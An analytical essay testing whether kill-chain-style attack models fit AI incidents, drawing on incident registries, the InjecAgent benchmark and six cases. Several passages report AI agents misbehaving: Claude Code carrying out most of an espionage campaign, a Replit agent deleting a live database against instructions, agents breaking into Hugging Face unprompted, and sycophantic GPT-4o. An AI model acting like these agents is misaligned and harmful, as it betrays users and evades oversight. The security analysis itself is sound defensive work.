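# Do staged attack models fit the ways AI systems fail?

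## Staged attack models and what they assume

A staged attack model describes an attack as a series of phases, so that defenders can find places to detect or stop it. The best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the American defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011 to describe how spies break into computer networks. Security teams now apply such models to artificial intelligence. But many AI harms involve no attacker, and some are over before a second phase could begin.

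Staged attack models fit one-shot, emergent and benign-user harms least well. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible example of each from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases. A single input, output or action completes a one-shot harm, leaving a defender no time to step in, as when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian with one wrong movement. An emergent harm arises from training or from interactions among models, people and institutions, and nobody can trace it to one faulty part or one act, as when a trading algorithm helps to cause a "flash crash". A benign-user harm follows from ordinary use by someone who did not intend it, as when police officers arrest the wrong person because of a face recognition match.

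The labels are provisional. If an investigator finds that a safety driver had several seconds to brake, or that one trader set off the crash on purpose, the case needs a different label. A case can also have two labels.

### The seven stages

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin wrote *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* about defending against advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that spend years trying to get economic, commercial or national security secrets. Ordinary incident response started after a break-in and attributed it to a fixable flaw. That was too late against a patient group that kept coming back, sometimes using flaws that no vendor yet knew about.

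Hutchins and colleagues took the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process, which is a worry for the side doing the targeting. They described an intrusion as a similar chain, which means a defender can interrupt it by stopping the intruder at any step.

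Their chain covers intrusions, or unauthorised entry into a system, but not harmful use by someone who is allowed to use the system. It has seven stages, and the paper lists tools a defender could use against each one.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Tools that detect it | Tools that hinder it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Web analytics | Firewall rules |
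| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a file | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention |
| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB stick | A vigilant user | Proxy filter, antivirus scan in transit, queuing |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw or a user's mistake | Intrusion detection on the machine | Patching, data execution prevention |
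| Installation | Puts a backdoor on the machine | Intrusion detection on the machine | Restricted file access, antivirus |
| Command and control | Connects the machine to an outside server and works it by hand | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules, intrusion prevention, slowed or redirected connections |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | Audit log | Bandwidth limits, decoy systems |

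The original table is more detailed. It crosses the seven stages with six verbs from military doctrine (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), which makes 42 cells, and Hutchins and colleagues fill 22 of them. The "destroy" column is empty, and the row for the seventh stage also has no entry under "deny" or "disrupt". Once an intruder has reached that stage, the listed tools can only record the theft, slow it down or lure the thief towards a decoy. Most of the scheme's defences are in the first six stages, and they don't help against a harm that begins and ends in the seventh.

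### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's evidence is a case from Lockheed Martin's own incident response team. On 3 March 2009 the team caught an email to five employees about a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe Reader that the company had documented in February but would not patch until 10 March. Opening the PDF would have installed a backdoor while displaying a harmless form. The form was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, so the analysts learned that the attacker had been doing research there.

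A second email came the next day from the same email address, but with a new subject, a missile defence conference, and different recipients, and it was sent from a different network address. Defenders could still block it because it used the same exploit, backdoor and control server, and the same simple encryption to hide the files inside the PDF.

The email of 23 March came from the same attacker, although it looked like someone else's work. The attacker had connected through the same network address as on 4 March, hidden the files with the same algorithm under a new key, and included the same backdoor. But the email had a new sender, new recipients and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". It carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a zero-day, a flaw previously unknown to Microsoft and the defenders, which Microsoft did not patch until 12 May. The defenders stopped this attempt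 too, and none of the three reached the seventh stage.

This example shows clearly how the method can work. An exploit that no patch could have stopped failed because the attacker had reused everything else from earlier attempts. But it is weak evidence that the method works in general, because one company chose one adversary and three failed attempts from its own files, and the paper could not include intrusions that the team never noticed.

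### The arithmetic of breaking one link

Hutchins and colleagues state that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain. They give no formula, but the reasoning has an obvious one. If an attacker must pass every stage, and passing one stage has no bearing on the chance of passing the next, then the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each of seven stages, and those chances multiply, the attack succeeds 1 time in 128. Michael Cloppert makes the same point without numbers in *Security Intelligence*, an article for the SANS training institute, where he argues that the more phases an exploit involves, the lower the adversary's chance of success. If the chance of passing any one stage is zero, the whole attack fails, so a defender with one perfect control can put it at any stage.

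An attack can also have only two stages. When someone who already has a chatbot account types one harmful request, the request has to get through and the output has to do damage. At the same 0.5 chance per stage, this succeeds 1 time in 4, which is 32 times as often as the seven-stage attack, though neither the attacker nor the defences have changed in quality. A control that cuts one stage from 0.5 to 0.05 makes either attack ten times less likely to succeed, bringing the seven-stage attack to 1 in 1,280 and the two-stage attack to 1 in 40. But the two-stage attack leaves only two places to put a control, instead of seven.

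Repeated attempts make the gap worse. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 89 of them against the long chain for a better than even chance of at least one success, but only three against the short chain. Hutchins and colleagues would object, fairly, that attempts are not independent, because a defender who studies each failure makes the next attempt harder. That is true only if the attacker comes back and the defender recognises them.

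The assumption of independence is the weaker part of the formula. Suppose half of all attackers are experts who pass any stage with probability 0.9, and the other half are novices who pass with probability 0.1. If every attacker tried every stage, the average pass rate at each would be 0.5, as before. But experts get through all seven stages 48% of the time and novices almost never do, so the overall success rate is about 24%. Multiplying the averages gives 1 in 128, or about 0.8%, which is too low by a factor of 30. The correct factor for each stage is the pass rate among attackers who have passed all the earlier ones, and few organisations have recorded enough attacks to estimate it.

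### Six assumptions, as tests

The kill chain fits the March 2009 emails because they met several conditions at once. Each condition can be written as a yes-or-no question about any incident.

1. Is there an adversary with a goal? An adversary is a person or group that intends the harm, or the unauthorised access that leads to it. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* defines a threat as persons with intent, opportunity and capability. Three Anthropic employees ran into the limits of this when they designed a risk score for accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. As Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, explain, the traditional equation multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. Imagine a novice who plays with a coding agent and ends up, without meaning to, with a working exploit that can spread by itself.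 Intent is zero, so the multiplied score is zero, and yet the exploit exists. They chose to add the components instead. Answer yes only if the record shows somebody who wanted the harm or the access.

2. Do the steps come in order, and is each one necessary? These are really two claims, and the arithmetic needs only necessity, since a product stays the same when its factors change places. Hutchins and colleagues assert both: an intruder can act on the objective only after passing the first six phases. Cloppert is more relaxed in the SANS article, where the chain has six stages, some of which may run in parallel or swap places. To answer, strike out each stage in turn and ask whether the harm could still have happened. One stage that the attacker could have done without is enough for a no.

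3. Does time pass between the steps? Someone has to notice delivery before exploitation, or exploitation before the data leaves. The 2011 paper describes intruders with "hands on the keyboard", and SANS has Cloppert observing that adversaries take time off too, though some groups seem to work in shifts. An AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools such as running code, does not need shifts. Guru and colleagues describe an espionage operation, disclosed in November 2025, in which an agent chained reconnaissance, exploitation, movement through the network and theft of data, deciding as it went. All the stages were there, but the human pauses between them had largely gone. The answer is yes if the people or programs on duty had long enough, between the first visible step and the harm, to do something.

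4. Does each step leave a trace? The basic unit of the 2011 method is the indicator, any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion, such as an email address, a file's fingerprint or a pattern of behaviour. Even on home ground this assumption holds only loosely. Cloppert concedes that reconnaissance often looks just like normal activity, and that the victim never sees weaponization happen and must infer it by taking the delivered file apart. A fair test therefore accepts traces that an analyst finds afterwards, like the copied conference form, provided they differ from what ordinary use would leave behind.

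5. Does someone cross a boundary without permission? For Hutchins and colleagues the essence of an intrusion is a payload that breaches a trusted boundary. Plenty of AI systems have no such boundary. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, requires no login by default, so anyone who finds an exposed copy can use it. Whoever does so may be up to no good, but there is no lock to pick and hence nothing to detect at the lock. Customers who misuse a service that they pay for are also inside from the start.

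6. Does the adversary return and reuse methods? The economic core of the 2011 argument is that intrusions only pay if the intruder reuses tools and infrastructure, and that each reuse hands the defender an advantage. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, offer a rough check on AI targets. They ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. About 65% of the addresses touched only one of the four decoys, and the typical address sent two or three requests. An address is not a person, and one group can spread its work over many. Still, the visitors sent large numbers of nearly identical prompts, so methods recurred even where individual visitors may not have. A yes here requires the same actor, or the same recognisable method, to appear more than once.

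The consequences depend on which assumption fails. If no adversary returns, a defender can still stop the attack at some stage but learns little that would help next time. If no time passes between stages, the model may still describe the event accurately afterwards, but nobody has a chance to prevent it. If a step was unnecessary, the 1 in 128 figure is wrong.

### Insiders and opportunists

Security people criticized the kill chain well before anyone applied it to AI. An employee who copies the customer database she works with every day, for example, doesn't need to research the target, build a weapon, deliver it, exploit a flaw, install a backdoor or connect to a control server. She skips six of the seven stages, so if an attacker has a 0.5 chance of passing each stage, her chance of success is 0.5. For the one remaining stage, the defender has the audit log, the bandwidth limit and the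 decoy.

Paul Pols built a successor model partly in response to this. *Unified Kill Chain*, a summary of his model, criticises the 2011 model for focusing on the perimeter and malware, excluding attacks from behind the perimeter, and having phases that attackers may bypass. Microsoft similarly criticises the 2011 model for being linear.

Another reason the model fits opportunists poorly is that it is meant for adversaries who spend significant time watching a target and planning, according to CrowdStrike's *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?*. Someone who scans the whole internet for vulnerable systems hasn't researched the particular victim and may never return, so defenders have little to detect at the first stage and no campaign to study.

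Defenders of staged models have several replies. One is that Hutchins and colleagues never claimed that their model covered these cases. They warn that careless analysts may apply the method to attackers it was never meant for, or even to harmless activity. They also point to models with phases made for insiders: Duran and co-workers had tied detection and countermeasures to how far a malicious insider had got, and Willison and Siponen had adapted a method from crime prevention. On this view, these cases need a different list of stages, but a staged model can still describe them. Cloppert goes further and thinks it matters little whether the flow is linear, because the chain is used to show how far an adversary has progressed, what damage that implies and what the investigators must do next.

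Cloppert's version is easier to defend because it treats the chain as a progress chart, which is still useful when attackers skip or reorder stages. But it gives up the claim that one control anywhere defeats the attacker, because the attacker may go around that control. Lockheed Martin still describes the chain as what adversaries "must complete". It is inconsistent to answer critics with Cloppert's looser reading and then quote this stricter one to justify a budget.

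The decoy servers suggest a partial defence of applying the model to opportunists, which the 2011 paper did not make. Scanners are often automated and therefore repetitive, and indicators rely on repetition. However, these indicators identify the tool and tell the defender little about who is using it or why.

### What the later models let go

The non-profit research organisation MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 as a catalogue of what intruders do after they get in. Its tactics are an adversary's goals, such as getting hold of passwords, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that, unlike the kill chain, ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and a single intrusion may not include all of them. The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks.

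So ATT&CK does not require an attacker to follow a set order or use every tactic, which means the multiplication no longer applies. A defence against one of the 15 tactics does not show that an attack will fail, because the attacker may not need that tactic. An attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative and joint sub-goals, can show routes that avoid a defended tactic, while a flat catalogue only lists the tactics those routes might use.

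Pols tried to keep a sequence while allowing for exceptions. His Unified Kill Chain, developed in 2017 with the security firm Fox-IT and Leiden University, merges the two earlier models into 18 phases. *The Unified Kill Chain* still describes an ordered arrangement from beginning to end, meant to cover both targeted and non-targeted attacks. But RootGuard's *Using The Unified Kill Chain Model to Analyse Individual Cyber Attacks* explains that an attack may skip phases, repeat them or take them out of order. "Break one link" therefore becomes a preference for links that many attacks share, and the summary of Pols's model recommends concentrating on the phases that occur most often instead of stopping every attack as early as possible. This advice is sensible, and it rests on counts of past attacks rather than the logic behind the original.

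ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for AI systems, and it has changed quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one phase of work, which ended with the April updates, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. Much of this work was about agents. The paper also reports a move to monthly releases. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK. ATLAS adds AI Model Access, which means gaining the ability to query a model or reach its internal weights, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise on. By September, Elzer and colleagues listed AI Attack Adaptation instead of AI Attack Staging, apparently a new name for the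 same tactic.

The AI Model Access tactic loosens the assumption that an attacker must break through a boundary, since an ordinary customer with an account can already query the model. Analysts still look for a weak link, though in a milder form. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, it mapped the observed behaviour onto ATLAS, drew the flow of the attacks and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on.

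Guru and colleagues used ATT&CK to classify attacks that used AI. They placed all 13,873 observations from 832 banned accounts in a category, but they had selected accounts with enough detail to map. The operation that scored highest for risk, the espionage campaign with the autonomous agent, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed in how the agent combined the techniques, and the version of ATT&CK then in use had no entry for that. The October release adds techniques that focus on AI or that AI enables, along with a campaign entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

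The later models all still assume an adversary. Cunningham and Dotter call ATLAS a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations, and none of its tactics describes what the police officers were doing in the wrongful arrest. The newest official scheme, a draft on attacks against agentic systems that the US standards institute NIST (2026) released for comment on 9 November, also assumes an attacker. It sorts attacks by learning method, by life cycle stage, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no category for harm that nobody intended, and is not meant to cover it.

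## Choosing documented AI incidents and recording their causes

Any comparison of methods depends on which incidents it includes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. None of these cases needs an outside attacker, so a kill chain would not fit most of them. By contrast, all 1,054 test cases in *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark for agents, contain an attacker's instruction. Each collection suits its makers' purpose, but using either one alone would decide the result in advance.

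Nobody has a complete list of AI failures, so an analyst can't sample them at random. The analyst can still make the test set fairer by choosing the selection rule before trying any method on the cases. The set should include cases with and without an adversary, cases with and without a break-in, and at least one case on which the kill chain ought to do well.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a written rule of this kind in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They sorted 199 agent incidents into 38 classes by where the agent worked and why its action did harm, then took the one or two best-documented incidents from each class. They ranked a company's own postmortem as the best documentation, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a published security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and, last, news reports alone. Such a rule makes it harder to choose cases to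 suit an argument. It also favours companies that publish postmortems, which is an acceptable bias in a study of causes.

Checking incidents against their sources is important. Wang and colleagues started with 253 incidents and had to correct details in 76, usually a number, a date or a model name. Two more conflicted with their sources. In one of those, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

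Drawing incidents from one archive is not enough either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of 695 agent incidents, reports a small comparison of two public archives. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, and only six appeared in both.

### Three answers for each incident

For each incident, an analyst should record whether there was an adversary, whether anyone crossed a boundary, and how many separate chances there were to stop the harm. Each answer needs a supporting sentence from a source. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) requires a word-for-word quotation for every record. It also helps to mark each answer as known or merely likely. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) recommends this because many facts about an incident never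 become public.

**Adversary.** As in the kill chain test, somebody must have wanted the harm or the access. That person's position relative to the agent is also worth recording. Wang and colleagues distinguish whoever wrote something the agent reads, the supplier of a component, a person talking to the agent, and the agent's owner.

Of the three answers, the one about the adversary is the easiest to agree on, though by a smaller margin than it first seems. Wang and colleagues had two AI models label each incident, and the models' answers about the adversary agreed with a κ of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A third model relabelled the 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the earlier answers, and for six of them it disagreed about whether there was an attacker.

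**Boundary.** The answer is yes if a person or an AI system gained access to a system or data without permission. Disobeying an instruction doesn't count, so the answer is no if an agent that holds the password to a live database changes the data during a ban on changes. The record should also include who or what crossed the boundary, since an agent can do so when no person wanted it to.

A moment counts as a chance to intervene if a person or program on duty could have noticed something wrong, had time to act, and had the means to stop or reduce the harm. Two moments are separate only if missing the first still leaves a real chance to intervene at the second.

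The fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, shows why that last condition matters. Fortune (2024) reported that a deceived employee sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers, and that about a week passed between the first contact and the company's inquiry. If the only check on each transfer was an employee who believed the same lie throughout, the 15 transfers amounted to one chance to stop the fraud. A bank or a second approver reviewing each payment would have added more. The record should therefore give a range, from a low count that merges all the chances that depended on the same person or control to a high count that lists them separately. Multiplying the probabilities for every chance in the high count, as if they were independent, would repeat the mistake in the kill chain's arithmetic.

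Most public records can't support even a range. For 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues found nothing in the sources about how safeguards had performed. Counting moments requires incidents that somebody has investigated in detail, and there are few of those.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the largest catalogue of agent failures that separates harm from demonstration. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They count a record as realised harm only if a real party suffered a consequence, so an attack that a researcher shows to be possible on a live product counts as a demonstration.

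| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Of the 184 records with realised harm, 87 (47%) had no adversary and 92 were attacks in the wild. The remaining five came from research or disclosure that affected real people, such as a demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not agreed to it.

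The 47% is a share of recorded harms. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times people used agents and how many times somebody attacked one. If the 87 accidents came from a billion ordinary sessions and the 92 harmful attacks from 10,000 attempts, an accident would happen about once in 11 million sessions and an attack would cause harm about once in 109 attempts, yet the table would look the same. The 95% in the second row doesn't measure danger either, because accidents that hurt nobody are rarely published.

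Records also cover incidents of different sizes. A malware campaign with many victims gets one record, and so does the loss of one person's files. A few prolific publishers strongly affect the totals. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, one independent research site was the first source for 75. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in 24% of the 336. Leaving out that site raised the figure to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%.

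The 47% depends just as much on what counts as an agent. The registry includes 44 records of physical machines that steer themselves without generative AI, and 43 of those involved realised harm. The published breakdowns imply that all 44 are failures with no adversary. Excluding these records lowers the share of realised harms with no adversary to 44 of 141, or 31%.

Wang and colleagues arrived at a much higher figure with a narrower scope. They included only incidents that involved agents built on language models and were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in the wild, 62 (86%) had no attacker. But they excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, which would probably remove the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, and they counted attack campaigns from threat reports separately.

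The share ranges from 31% to 86%, depending on defensible choices about scope. I would not rely on any single figure in that range, but even 31% is too large to leave to a method that starts by assuming an adversary.

The gap between harms and demonstrations is more robust. Only five of the registry's 285 disclosures and research demonstrations involved realised harm. In the collection by Wang and colleagues, 88 of the 89 demonstrated attacks had an adversary, as expected of attacks, while most of the real harm involved no adversary. A security team that learns about AI failures mainly from security research will therefore see an attacker in almost every case.

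### An audit of one benchmark

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to examine what InjecAgent leaves out. The benchmark tests prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a language model reads so that the model follows them. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use with each of 62 attacks, 30 aimed at direct harm and 32 at stealing data. This produces 1,054 cases but only 62 different attacks.

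Each case hides the attacker's instruction in a tool's reply. Kumar and colleagues matched the tools to the 12 kinds of system in their registry and found that the cases covered three of them, with 434 resembling workplace assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. The count of three depends on their mapping, which doesn't treat the benchmark's generic testing software as a fourth kind. More importantly, whatever the mapping, all 1,054 cases begin with an attacker, while the registry has 92 failures that began without one.

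This is hardly a fault in InjecAgent, which is meant to test prompt injection. But a good score is misleading if a buyer treats it as evidence that an agent is safe in general. Testing for the other failures would require varying the agent's workload, permissions and chances of recovery, without any hostile text.

Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells agent-security products, which bears on what they collected and how they coded it. The public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, is on a security vendor's domain. They also use the records to generate scenarios for their own security testing, so they have an interest in finding gaps in an academic benchmark. One curator made or settled the first labels, and the second reviewer could see those labels while checking them, so there is no independent measure of agreement. A correction process outside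 the employer's control was still only planned in September.

I don't think this conflict overturns the main finding. Anyone can check that InjecAgent's cases all contain an attacker, and Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University found an even larger share of accidents in their own collection. The conflict is a better reason to distrust fine distinctions, such as whether a borderline record counts as an attack in the wild.

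### Intent is not intrusion

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI, so it can be used to check a registry of agents. Its *MIT* page lists labels for 988 incidents under a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Software labelled 560 of the incidents unintentional (57%), 416 intentional (42%) and 12 "other".

The 416 are not necessarily attacks, because this taxonomy counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing some goal. One of its examples is an AI system that somebody programmed to be biased. A company that knowingly deploys such a system causes harm intentionally without having to break into anything.

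The other labels on the same page suggest that most of the intentional harm in this archive doesn't look like the intrusions for which Lockheed Martin built its chain. Only 283 incidents come under "malicious actors and misuse", so at least 133 of the intentional ones must be under other labels. Of those 283, 193 are fraud or targeted manipulation and 84 are disinformation or surveillance, which leaves six for the category that includes cyberattacks. Even if those six and all 76 incidents under "privacy and security" were break-ins, they would make up only 82 of the 988 incidents, or 8%. The true share could be higher, because each incident gets a single category and a break-in that served a fraud may appear only as fraud.

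An older sample gives a very different split. Annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology classified 100 incidents, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows 72 accidents, 24 unclear cases and 4 that were deliberate or expected. The annotators judged intent from the viewpoint of the people responsible for the system, so a case where an outsider tricked a system into misbehaving could count as an accident because its owners would not have expected it. The 4% and the 42% therefore measure different things, and plotting them on one line would be misleading.

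According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of AI incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all reports.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, come closest to separating malicious intent from intrusion. Two of them reviewed 499 incidents involving generative AI, coded most of them independently and settled every disagreement. They found malicious use in 198 incidents (40%) and weakness to adversarial prompting, where a hostile prompt makes the system misbehave, in 19 (4%). An incident could be counted in both groups. In most of the malicious cases, people used the system to make deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people. These users did not need to defeat the system first, so there is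 little to record under the "exploitation" stage of a kill chain.

Li and colleagues' figures for harm are looser than those in the registry because they assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anyone suffered. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong. Kumar and colleagues would have asked for evidence of the consequence.

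The Arup fraud was malicious but involved no intrusion. Arup's chief information officer told the World Economic Forum (2025) that it "wasn't even a cyberattack in the purest sense", because the criminals had compromised none of the firm's systems. The reverse happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when AI agents got into the company's internal systems during a test at OpenAI. Wang and colleagues record that no attacker directed them. A single column headed "malicious" would group Arup with the espionage campaign and Hugging Face with the Replit accident. It would not show whether an intrusion occurred, which is the difference that matters most to a model of intrusions.

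### What the archives leave out

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public archive. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it, record it and report it. The archive must then pick up the report and decide that it is within scope. The biases at these filters multiply. For example, a harm with a 90% chance of passing each filter reaches the archive 53% of the time, while one with a 50% chance reaches it less than 2% of the time. The first might be a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user that spreads online, and the second a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

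Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 of them from just 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors pass on incidents they read about in the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) therefore warns against assuming that the database represents what happens in the world, since it reflects the habits of those who report.

Press interest can bias incident counts in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention brings in more reports as AI spreads, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage, and suggests that under-reporting is the stronger effect. I can't tell whether the net bias is toward attacks or accidents. Archives may contain too much deepfake fraud because it makes a good story, but attackers hide what they do, and hardly anyone reports a failed attack.

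Labels assigned by machines add further uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The causal labels, which include intent, were the easiest for the models. Every model matched the answers the reviewers eventually agreed on more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other.

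That result is encouraging, but it rests on only 30 judgements, three causal labels for each of ten incidents. One of the three labels is whether the harm arose before or after deployment, and 97% of incidents in the whole database are "after". A model could get almost a third of the marks by always giving that answer, so the result is weak evidence about intent in particular. Reviewers and models also worked from the same reports, so a journalist's mistake would have affected both. The human annotators at Georgetown found intent unclear in 24 of 100 incidents, whereas the software labelled only 12 of 988 as "other". The samples and definitions differ, but I suspect the software often assigns an intent when the reports don't contain enough evidence for one.

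Gradual harm is the worst gap in incident archives, because they record events. Li and colleagues note that both archives they used define an incident as a single event, and one also requires it to be sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about emotional dependence and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce anything a newspaper could report on a particular day.

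Even famous cases can be hard to fit into one record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, could not say exactly when the incident began or ended, or whether it was one incident or one for each family. A few records can also represent thousands of events. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records for 2025, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations.

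This gap makes staged models seem to fit better than they do. A harm that builds up over months, with no identifiable first step, is among the hardest to divide into phases, and it is also unlikely to reach an archive. A test set drawn only from the best-documented sudden events would leave out the cases that the kill chain is least likely to fit.

### The six incidents

The following six incidents cover all four combinations of adversary and boundary. The answers are preliminary and may change after a closer reading of each case.

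| Incident | Adversary | Boundary crossed | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Yes, played by researchers | Yes, in a demonstration | No |
| Arup deepfake fraud, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | No | Hard to establish |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No | Yes, by AI agents | Yes |

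This report includes the espionage campaign because it is the incident most likely to fit the kill chain. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page describes a group with reported links to the Chinese state that used Anthropic's coding agent to automate most of its work. If a staged model can't describe spies breaking into networks, it is unlikely to describe the other five incidents.

EchoLeak is a prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a crafted email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. It comes closest of the six to a one-shot harm and represents the disclosures and demonstrations that make up more than half of the registry. Kumar and colleagues code it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer, although the paper they cite calls it a "real-world" exploit.

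The Arup case involved a determined adversary and a large loss but no computer break-in, so it tests whether the stages still help when criminals deceive a person instead.

In the Replit case, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database while working on an ordinary task, despite instructions to change nothing. I chose it as the case of harm involving a benign user because the company confirmed the loss and nobody had attacked the agent.

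The GPT-4o update made OpenAI's chatbot excessively flattering until the company withdrew it. The behaviour came from training and reached a great many users at once, most of whom would have had nothing specific to report. It is the weakest of the six incidents as a record of harm, but it is in the set because a rule requiring a clear victim and a clear date would exclude this kind of failure altogether.

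The Hugging Face case fits the usual categories worst. Many agents took part in an intrusion that no person had ordered, so it has the steps of an attack without an adversary in the ordinary sense. Some analysts will want to call the agents the adversary. Doing so changes the first answer in the table from no to yes, and also changes much of what we can claim a staged model explains.

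## Fitting attacks and misuse to stages

The kill chain should fit the espionage campaign better than it fits any of the other five incidents. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

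The operators had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and the system divided the work into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. The operators' main role was to approve the bigger steps, such as exploiting a flaw Claude had found or using stolen passwords to reach more systems.

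| Kill chain stage | What happened in the campaign |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Operators chose targets, then Claude catalogued their systems and looked for weaknesses |
| Weaponization | Claude wrote attack code for a flaw it had found |
| Delivery | Claude sent the code to the target once an operator had approved |
| Exploitation | The code gave Claude access to the target's network |
| Installation | Claude established a foothold and, in one example, created a backdoor user account |
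| Command and control | Claude ran commands remotely, and the operators' system kept track of each break-in across sessions |
| Actions on objectives | Claude copied data and sorted it by intelligence value, and operators approved what to take |

All seven stages have an entry, so the chain describes the attack well, but it shows less well what the attacker had to do. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude created the backdoor account after extracting the password records and before downloading the results. Installation therefore came in the middle of the seventh stage, and the theft could have gone ahead without that account. The chain also has no separate stage for stealing passwords and moving between systems, which make up one of the six phases Anthropic describes.

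Defenders had some time to intervene, though not much. In another example, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, write the attack code, break in and look around, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. A security team at the target could have noticed the scanning, the attack on the flaw, the stolen passwords being tried on one system after another, the new account or the large download. The team would have had up to five chances to intervene, all within about a working day.

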